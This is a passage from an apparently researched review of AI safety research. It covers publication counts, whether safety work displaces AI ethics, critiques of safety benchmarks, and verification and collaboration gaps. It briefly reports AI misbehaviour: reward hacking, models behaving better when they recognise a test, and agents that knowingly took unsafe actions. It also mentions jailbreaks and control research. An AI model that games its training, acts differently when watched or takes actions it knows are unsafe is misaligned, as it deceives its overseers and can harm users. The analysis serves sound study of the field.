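Silva and Oduro looked at academic publishing more broadly, using the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model sorted the papers, and a related model examined the 8,374 likely candidates more closely. They defined "safety" as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

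The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. At the four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. More than half of the 254 race-focused papers in the collection came from the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract.

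The sorting seems reasonably reliable. A model from a different developer agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. One of the authors reviewed the 131 cases where the models disagreed and sided with the study's original label in 73% of them. The definitions matter more. They put most research on social bias in language models under ethics, which partly explains the near-absence of race from safety papers, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. So they also checked the vocabulary of the race-focused papers, whatever their category, and found that only three of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety.

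The publication counts give little support to the claim of distraction. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years, and their overall share did not fall. Safety and ethics together grew from 5% to 12% of accepted papers, so safety gained share from other AI research rather than from ethics. The best evidence of displacement comes from the machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025. But that share could also have fallen because ethics research grew more slowly than the rest of a fast-growing field.

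Most of the new safety research was not directly about catastrophe either. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were on interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. By this count, papers focused on race outnumbered these 28 by nine to one.

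That comparison probably understates research on catastrophic risk. Some people study interpretability because they fear loss of control, even if their abstracts don't mention it, and the collection leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. Still, 28 papers in six years addressed catastrophic risk directly, which makes it hard to argue that the topic has taken over these conferences.

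### Deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that even researchers who study AI's present harms pay little attention to deskilling, where people lose abilities because they leave tasks to AI, or to chatbot addiction. The evidence they review includes a study in which doctors who perform colonoscopies did worse without AI assistance after being continuously exposed to it. In another study, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

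This evidence is weaker than the evidence on discrimination. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so the association does not show that chatbots made them lonely. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the studies rely on self-reports from a single point in time, and that many cover narrow groups. Addiction to generative AI is not yet a formal diagnosis.

A keyword search covered titles and abstracts from leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2022 and 2025. In 2025, ten of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Across the whole period, two papers were about addiction and none were about deskilling. Seven AI developers gave these threats similarly little weight in their technical documents. The search will miss papers that use other terms, but even if the true number for 2025 were ten times higher, the subject would account for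 only about half a percent of that year's papers.

The subjects with the most papers were false or misleading output, and discrimination and hate speech, all of which are present harms. Malicious use, which includes biological and chemical weapons, had far fewer. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons some harms get more study, which they describe as largely their own perception: the law obliges companies to deal with some harms, others hurt sales, some are easier to identify in a piece of text, some promise quick publications, and academics tend to follow industry. Fear of extinction is not one of the five. A company that profits when people use its chatbot more has little reason to study overuse, regardless of its views on superintelligence.

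### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

Experiments can test whether concern about one AI risk reduces public concern about another, which counts of papers cannot show. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

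Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people across all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

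Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for campaigning and policy organisations, similarly argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern about AI rises when campaign messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

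The caution is justified because concern does not have to be divided between risks the way funding does. A survey respondent can rate both risks a nine, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to both. The people who award grants and set regulators' priorities are also few, and they have heard the arguments about AI for years, whereas participants in the experiments read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions have shifted their agendas, money and expertise.

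*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does look at institutions. It breaks the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms into premises and judges it largely unsupported, since attention to present harms held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. But the paper relies heavily on a review of evidence from 2023, which it calls suggestive, and that period may be too short to show changes in budgets.

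### Where the two kinds of research overlap

Some research helps with both present and catastrophic harms, so choosing between them is not always necessary. Safety and ethics researchers share concerns about opaque models and human oversight, although they form largely separate networks of authors. Silva and Oduro needed detailed rules to tell the two fields apart. They classified a technique that keeps training data private as ethics, but an attack that extracts private data from a large language model as safety. They classified research on how a model reasons as safety, but research on explaining its decision to the person affected as ethics.

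Flattery is another shared problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard link agreeable chatbots to addiction. Strauss and colleagues list flattery among the risks of everyday use, along with "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. A model that learns to please its assessors instead of doing what they intended is also a small example of the failure behind the loss-of-control scenario. Chalkidis and Søgaard would also use alignment methods against deskilling, by rewarding models during training for making users think. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to usage records, which could reveal biased treatment and early signs that people are bypassing safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

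The two fields differ more in their methods. Silva and Oduro recorded which methods and kinds of evidence each abstract described, and a paper could have several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
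| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of this difference arises because no AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot study its effects on people and test models instead. But test scores do not show whether patients at a particular hospital received worse care, so a safety team that never studies people or products in use will miss that kind of harm.

The two aims sometimes call for different measures. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may help people now but do nothing about some existential risks. Measures meant to make models safer can also do harm. Silva and Oduro cite several papers that found toxicity filters and alignment training disadvantaged some users, especially speakers of African American English. More money for safety would not fix this unless some of it paid for studies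 of whom these measures harm.

### What would show crowding out

Showing that catastrophic-risk research takes resources from research on present harms requires tracing where those resources came from. Suppose a foundation spends $6 million a year on algorithmic bias and $4 million on other subjects, then adds $5 million for catastrophic risk. If a new donor supplies the money, the share for bias falls from 60% to 40%, but no bias project loses funding. If the foundation instead takes $3 million of it from the bias programme, that programme loses half its budget. The share for bias falls in both cases, but catastrophic-risk research crowds out bias research only in the second.

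*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* compares publications, funding and policy uptake for research on algorithmic bias and on the moral status of robots. It finds similar levels of publication but large differences in funding and policy influence, and states that this does not demonstrate displacement. To demonstrate displacement, researchers would need grant records from before and after a funder took up catastrophic risk, including rejected applications and closed programmes.

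Hiring records could show whether universities turned posts in AI ethics into posts in safety, and whether doctoral students changed subject when fellowships became available. Regulators' staffing and meeting records could show whether policy time shifted in the same way. The most persuasive test would use a sudden change, such as a large donor entering or leaving the field. If ethics hiring fell at universities that received new safety money but held steady at similar ones that did not, the critics would have evidence of displacement. If it rose at both, they could still argue that present harms are neglected, but they would need another explanation for the neglect.

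## The view that the research is of the wrong kind

Some researchers agree that catastrophic AI risk deserves study but doubt that more papers like the existing ones would help. They object that outsiders rarely check results, that popular safety tests often measure something other than safety, that researchers studying related problems work separately, and that much of the writing is too abstract to guide a decision. People can hold this view whether they want the field to grow or think it already gets too much attention.

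### Results that outsiders have not checked

Showing that a model will never help anyone build a weapon takes far more evidence than showing that it can write code, because one working program proves it can code, but nobody can try every possible dangerous request. Suppose testers send 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. They can be 95% confident only that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 1,000. Over a million such requests, it could still comply with up to about 3,000. Even that estimate doesn't hold if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

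In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims need stricter checks than ordinary machine-learning results, including attempts by outside teams to break them. The case is stronger where developers test their own models. To find out how common such checks are, Navaie registered a protocol for a study of at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each paper for five practices. Registering it in advance makes it harder to choose the measures after seeing the results. By July 2026, Navaie had reported only a pilot of ten papers, coded by Navaie alone.

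| Practice | Papers in the pilot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or limitations | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

No paper cited a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nearly all discussed limitations, but Navaie describes this test as deliberately lenient, since any substantive discussion would pass.

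Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. The arithmetic supports this if the ten papers are a random sample and were coded correctly. If 28% of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random ten would include none only about 4% of the time. But one person coded all the papers and also proposes a code of practice to fix the problem. The same result across 30 papers with two coders would be much stronger evidence, and would lower the upper limit from 28% to about 11%.

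The pilot also does not show whether other teams checked the results later. Replications usually come after publication, so a paper can fail this test even if several teams have since confirmed its findings. Navaie did not code ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so the pilot does not show that safety research is worse than the rest of the field.

Navaie separately scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Navaie writes that every group of papers scored near zero on independent verification, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without outside ones. These scores suggest that many teams test their own work carefully but lack outside checks, which is a smaller failing than not testing at all.

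### Safety scores that track general ability

More than nine in ten of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined used automated metrics. If those metrics don't measure safety, many of the papers are less informative than they seem.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for widely used safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.

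Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and near zero means no relationship. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

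| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
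| Sycophancy | Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, leave its safety methods unchanged and still report progress on TruthfulQA. More capable models did worse on the safety benchmarks for sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

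The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

A safety gain may be real even if the benchmark correlates highly with capability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, but the benchmark then can't show whether safety research contributed. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would also be unrelated to capability. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, which reasons from general arguments about advanced AI to research problems, a counterproductive guide for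 the field. Their correlations can't establish that, because a benchmark may be a poor measure of a real problem.

Later researchers found further problems with safety scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right).

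A program that labels every record "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe (a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1). That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. F1 also had a 76% correlation with scores on a standard knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that models correctly passed had a correlation of only 16%.

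Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusal from failure, so a weak model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once and describe their analysis as exploratory, but a buyer could easily choose a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

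Most benchmarks also ignore how bad a failure would be. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates, and that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. A model that insults a user could therefore get the same score as one that gives a user a workable weapon design. About 81% tested only for known dangers specified in advance, so they would probably miss a new kind of failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds that the 40 agent benchmarks it reviews cover many risks but use immature methods. In several of those benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, which a test of knowledge alone would miss.

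### Separate networks of authors

Ethics researchers audit AI systems and study them in use more often than safety researchers do, so they could supply some of the missing checks. But the two groups seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation using papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords associated with safety or ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442, split almost evenly between the two fields, with about a tenth mixed.

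Roytburg and Miller analysed co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers in their data who had at least two papers. They labelled each researcher as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their work. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If safety and ethics specialists had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

The 83.1% needs a caveat, because just over half of these authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), and the three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration they counted was between people on one side or the other. They must have either left out mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, but they do not say which. If they left out mixed authors, the 83.1% omits the people most likely to connect the fields.

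Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart authors are, based on their joint papers. If Ana has written one paper with Ben, they are at a distance of 1. If Ben has written four with Chloe, they are at a distance of a quarter, so Ana is two steps from Chloe, at a distance of 1.25. By this measure, the separation between safety and ethics is real but moderate. Distances between safety and ethics authors tended to be longer than distances within either field, although the averages were similar. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

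The evidence is weaker that the links between the fields are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but also on 52.9% when the labels were assigned at random. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut that group's share to zero in both cases. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from how researchers at these conferences generally collaborate.

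People can also learn from papers by authors they have never worked with. Roytburg and Miller did not count citations or compare the quality of mixed and separate teams, so they show a social divide but not that it makes the research worse.

### From scenarios to usable studies

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the wider field's methods in a 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the dominant approach to existential risk, which they called "techno-utopian", ties the study of extinction to a moral outlook that does not represent humanity as a whole. They also objected to its ambiguous definitions, arbitrary categories and neglect of methods from established risk assessment. Bostrom's definition, for example, requires an analyst to decide whether an event has drastically curtailed humanity's potential. That depends on what the potential is, and people from different moral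 traditions will disagree about it.

The criticism applies better to some AI research than to the rest. Researchers can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without a theory of humanity's long-term future, but they probably need one to rank AI against climate change as an existential risk.

Chin responded to the vagueness by mapping six catastrophic risks step by step. The hardest to map was a sudden AI takeover, for which he used a work of fiction. People who argue for this risk usually go no further than claiming that a superintelligent AI would seek power whatever its goals. Chin's maps show where someone could intervene, but he did not estimate how likely or severe the outcomes would be.

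A study of AI risk is more useful if it covers exposure, vulnerability and response as well as the hazard itself, as studies of natural disasters commonly do. If the hazard is an earthquake, exposure is who and what is in the area it shakes, vulnerability is how easily they are harmed, and response is what people do to limit the damage. The same earthquake kills far fewer people where buildings are strong and rescuers arrive quickly.

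One of Chin's pathways is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A precedent from before modern AI is the Stuxnet worm, which reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. A study of an AI-assisted attack on an electricity grid might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | What researchers measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How often attackers take over a replica of the grid's control system | 30% of attempts with the AI model, 5% without |
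| Exposure | People who depend on that system | 30 million |
| Vulnerability | People whose supplier cannot switch to manual control, and their death rate once backup fuel runs out after three days | 10 million people; 1 in 10,000 die each day |
| Response | Time engineers need to restore power | 21 days |

A successful attack would kill 1,000 people a day for 18 days, or 18,000 in total. With one serious attempt a year, the expected toll is 5,400 deaths a year with the model and 900 without it, so the model adds 4,500. A general warning about AI and cyberattacks could not distinguish the deaths the model adds from the 900 expected without it.

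A government can also use the study to compare measures. A safeguard that removed half of the model's help would lower the success rate to 17.5% and the expected toll to 3,150. Spare equipment that restored power in ten days would lower the expected toll to 2,100, so the government might buy the equipment first.

Even so, 18,000 deaths would be far fewer than the several million in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. At the same daily death rate, an attack would have to cut off 100 million people for about ten months to kill 3 million. The rate would probably rise as food and water ran short, so researchers would need to study that increase next.

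Some risks are harder to study this way. Researchers can attack a replica of a power grid, but they cannot test an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Some disasters also come from interactions that nobody would anticipate. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, one large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading programs helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the US stock market within half an hour, though most of the loss was quickly recovered. If governments funded only research on risks with a clear pathway to harm, they could neglect the risks that are hardest to trace.

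### Quality needs people and money

One reply to these criticisms is that young fields often begin with loose methods and improve them as they grow. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, makes this case cautiously. Independent researchers re-examined several of its most-cited benchmarks and found that they needed substantial correction, which the review treats as a sign of a maturing field. It also reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict. Some safety research therefore seems to achieve something that greater capability alone would not.

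Better methods often require more resources. When Wang and colleagues tested seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. A team with the resources to test only seven models might have reported a trade-off between the two benchmarks that does not exist.

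Independent checking also takes a lot of work. Suppose 90 researchers produce new results, and checking a result takes half as much work as producing it. Checking everything would take 45 more people. Without them, 30 of the 90 would have to switch to checking, and the number of new results would fall by a third. Navaie suggests a smaller commitment, in which funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. If nine of the 90 did this checking, they could cover about a fifth of the results, which might be enough if they chose the ones that companies and governments rely on.

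More money can also make the research worse. Ren and colleagues warn that grants favouring safety give researchers a reason to present capability work as safety work, so a larger budget could attract more of the papers that critics complain about. Navaie proposes that conferences require replication files and a report from an outside team before they accept a strong safety claim. A company that paid for such checks alone would lose time to its rivals, but under a shared rule everyone who wanted to publish there would have to do the same.

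## How much research there is

Counts of the research on catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they include different things. People who think the risk gets too little attention, too much, or the wrong kind are all making assumptions about how much research exists.

### Safety papers at three conferences

The most detailed count, from 2026, covers every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The AI safety class covered work on frontier AI and on misalignment.

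| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The share of papers on safety grew 25-fold, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This affects the number of safety papers more than the percentage, because the three conferences have similar shares of them. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 (5,286, by Silva and Oduro's count) and 8.3% are on safety, the 2026 total will be about 1,440 safety papers, almost twice the 2025 total.

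A model that reads only titles and abstracts will make mistakes, and these matter most when safety papers are rare. If it wrongly labels 2 in every 1,000 other papers as safety, about 22 of the 999 safety papers counted for 2026 would be errors, but so would about five of the nine counted for 2019. The true increase would then be about 55-fold. If the model instead missed nine safety papers in 2019, the increase would be about 12-fold. The rise since 2023 is more reliable, because every year since then has at least 100 safety papers.

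Some of the growth may also reflect a change in vocabulary. From 2020 to 2022 the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model. A researcher who presented such work as a reliability problem in 2019 might now present it as a defence against jailbreaks, and the classifier could count it as safety. The people who built the dataset accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and they published their rules and the model's reasoning for each paper so others can check them. They found a safety share of 6.1% for 2025, close to the 6.4% that Silva and Oduro found using different models and ten conferences.

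Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The dataset's builders searched the full texts for a list of these organisations and their funders, and found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers with available texts from 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the change. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the charitable funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers across all years, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

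### How many of them concern catastrophe

Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers are about interpretability (657) or alignment training (457). Researchers can do either kind of work to reduce catastrophic risk or to make a chatbot more useful. The number of papers on catastrophic risk therefore depends on which topics are counted. Each row of the table adds topics to the row above.

| Topics counted | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all papers |
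|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (55), scheming and deception (34), policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8), biorisk (3) | 126 | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Plus scalable oversight (164), monitoring (53), agent foundations (27), control (9), model organisms (5) | 384 | 16.5% | 0.7% |
| Plus red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) | 869 | 37.3% | 1.6% |
| All safety topics | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |

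The first row comes closest to the catastrophic scenarios, with tests of whether a model could help build a weapon and studies of models that pursue hidden aims. The topics in the second row mostly prepare for AI that people cannot fully trust or check. Scalable oversight, for example, means supervising a model on tasks too hard for its supervisors to judge alone. Control means getting useful work from a model while preventing it from doing damage, even if it is trying to. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. The third row adds attacks on current models and defences against them, in papers whose subjects range from insults to instructions for bioweapons.

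The total is about 18 times the number in the first row, so two people could use the same data and report that 4% or 0.2% of these papers address catastrophic risk. The builders considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes disagreed.

The counts are also least reliable for the small categories, which include the research closest to catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro nearly match this count on the total size of AI safety research, but they found only 28 papers whose main subject was control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, compared with 101 in the equivalent categories here. The extra data from 2026 explain part of the gap, since that year supplied 43% of all the safety papers, but Silva and Oduro also covered seven conferences that this count leaves out.

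### Other definitions and other totals

Counting only papers that use the field's name gives a much lower total. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 publications from the Scopus database with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They date from 1995 to June 2025, and 81.58% are from the last five years. Three conferences accepted more safety papers than that in 2025 alone, with a total of 744.

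The main reason is probably that a paper on interpretability or jailbreaks doesn't have to contain either phrase. Bostrom's comparison of "dung beetle" with "human extinction" had the same weakness. The 608 publications may not include every match, because Azmi and colleagues describe them at one point as the most cited. Their figures are more useful for showing the trend. About 198 date from 2024, and another 120 from the first half of 2025.

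Following citations finds more papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, started with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then read the 3,000 or so that it had confidently classified as being about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers, but it favours work similar to the starting papers and contains few blog posts.

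Even 4,000 is probably an undercount. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. If safety papers are accepted at the same rate as others, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from between 3,300 and 5,000 submissions. Authors often resubmit rejected papers, so the number of separate papers is lower, but one year's submissions could still include about as many papers as the whole database. According to the post, most of the 4,000 papers are not substantive and mainly serve academic careers. This is the impression of someone who had spent about a month learning the field, and nobody has tested it on a sample of the papers.

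The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines AI safety research much more broadly, as work to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, with minimal side effects, in real-world use. The centre's staff labelled articles by this definition, and ETO trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on English-language AI articles. The definition includes bias, explainability and the reliability of self-driving cars. It usually leaves out public-policy research, and it would exclude an article on how widespread use of AI might destabilise governments.

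People often quote an older ETO estimate that about 2% of AI research concerns safety, which falls within the 1–3% that Bengio and colleagues gave in *Science*. The ETO estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and comparing it with the conference figures can't show how fast the field has grown since, because those figures use a narrower definition of safety and a narrower set of AI papers. Even a broad definition of safety can yield a low percentage if the total includes thousands of routine applications of AI in medicine or engineering.

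The next table lists the main current counts. Its last two rows cover documents on global catastrophic risk and staff at safety organisations.

| Count | Date | What was counted | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference classification | 2026 | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Frontier AI safety and misalignment | 2,328 of 55,794; 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | 2026 | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 of 69,290; 6.4% in 2025 |
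| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2026 | Papers at leading machine-learning and language conferences, 2022–2025 | Keywords, including discrimination and misinformation | Roughly 12% in 2025 |
| Azmi and colleagues | 2025 | Scopus publications, 1995 to June 2025 | Contains "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | 2026 | Papers found mainly through citations | Claude's judgement | Nearly 4,000 |
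| Jehn and colleagues | 2025 | Documents in OpenAlex, July 2024 | Mentions "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" | 3,437 |
| Staff estimate | 2025 | Full-time equivalents at more than 100 organisations | Technical safety, policy or advocacy | About 1,100 |

Chalkidis and Søgaard report a share for 2025 that is about twice that of the two classifications above, largely because they include harms that the others class as ethics or reliability.

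### What conference counts miss

Machine-learning conferences mostly publish technical results, so they are a poor place to look for governance research. By the 2025 staff estimate, about 500 people worked full time on AI policy, governance and advocacy, nearly half of the field. Yet only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 1.5%, are on policy and strategy. Much governance research appears in reports or blog posts instead. It has also grown, with the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rising from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025.

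Some technical work on catastrophic risk is also missing from conference papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links to that year's papers and posts by research topic. It lists 22 entries for control, while the three conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years. Someone who relied on conference papers would conclude that hardly anyone works on control.

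Arb Research's list has gaps and errors. It leaves out misuse, policy and strategy, and its authors spent only about two hours on each topic. One reader found that the titles of the three outputs listed for their organisation did not exist, apparently because a language model had invented them. But the control papers are a recognised part of the field, and a few faulty entries would not close a gap of that size.

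Research inside companies is even harder to measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify them by title. The share on safety had risen at OpenAI and fallen steadily at Anthropic. The paper acknowledges that Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company published more about its products, not because it did less safety research. The three companies' percentages are also not comparable, because blog posts and indexed papers are different kinds of publication.

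The analysis cannot include research that companies don't publish. Its author reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind described difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but if true, a fall in publications could mean stricter publishing rules rather than less research. Published work is also easy to miss. After IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* appeared, a reader pointed out Google DeepMind papers it had left out.

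### The literature on global catastrophic risk

The older literature on threats to humanity also covers AI. Jehn and colleagues searched the OpenAlex database in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The annual number of relevant documents grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. That year, the literature on catastrophic risks from any cause was only about one and a half times the size of the AI safety output at three conferences, and the number of safety papers at those conferences has since increased more than sevenfold.

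To see what the documents were about, Jehn and colleagues grouped those that cite many of the same works, a method called bibliographic coupling. This produced ten groups relevant to the field, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. AI was the most prominent hazard, with climate change close behind. The AI group includes warnings, but also papers that call the risk exaggerated and papers on the moral status of AI.

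The field is smaller than the count of 3,437 documents suggests. Some use "existential risk" in another sense, such as the danger an illness poses to a single patient. About half shared too few references with the rest to join the main network, in some cases because OpenAlex's reference lists were incomplete. Jehn and colleagues excluded these, along with groups of documents on unrelated subjects, and kept 1,105 for their detailed review.

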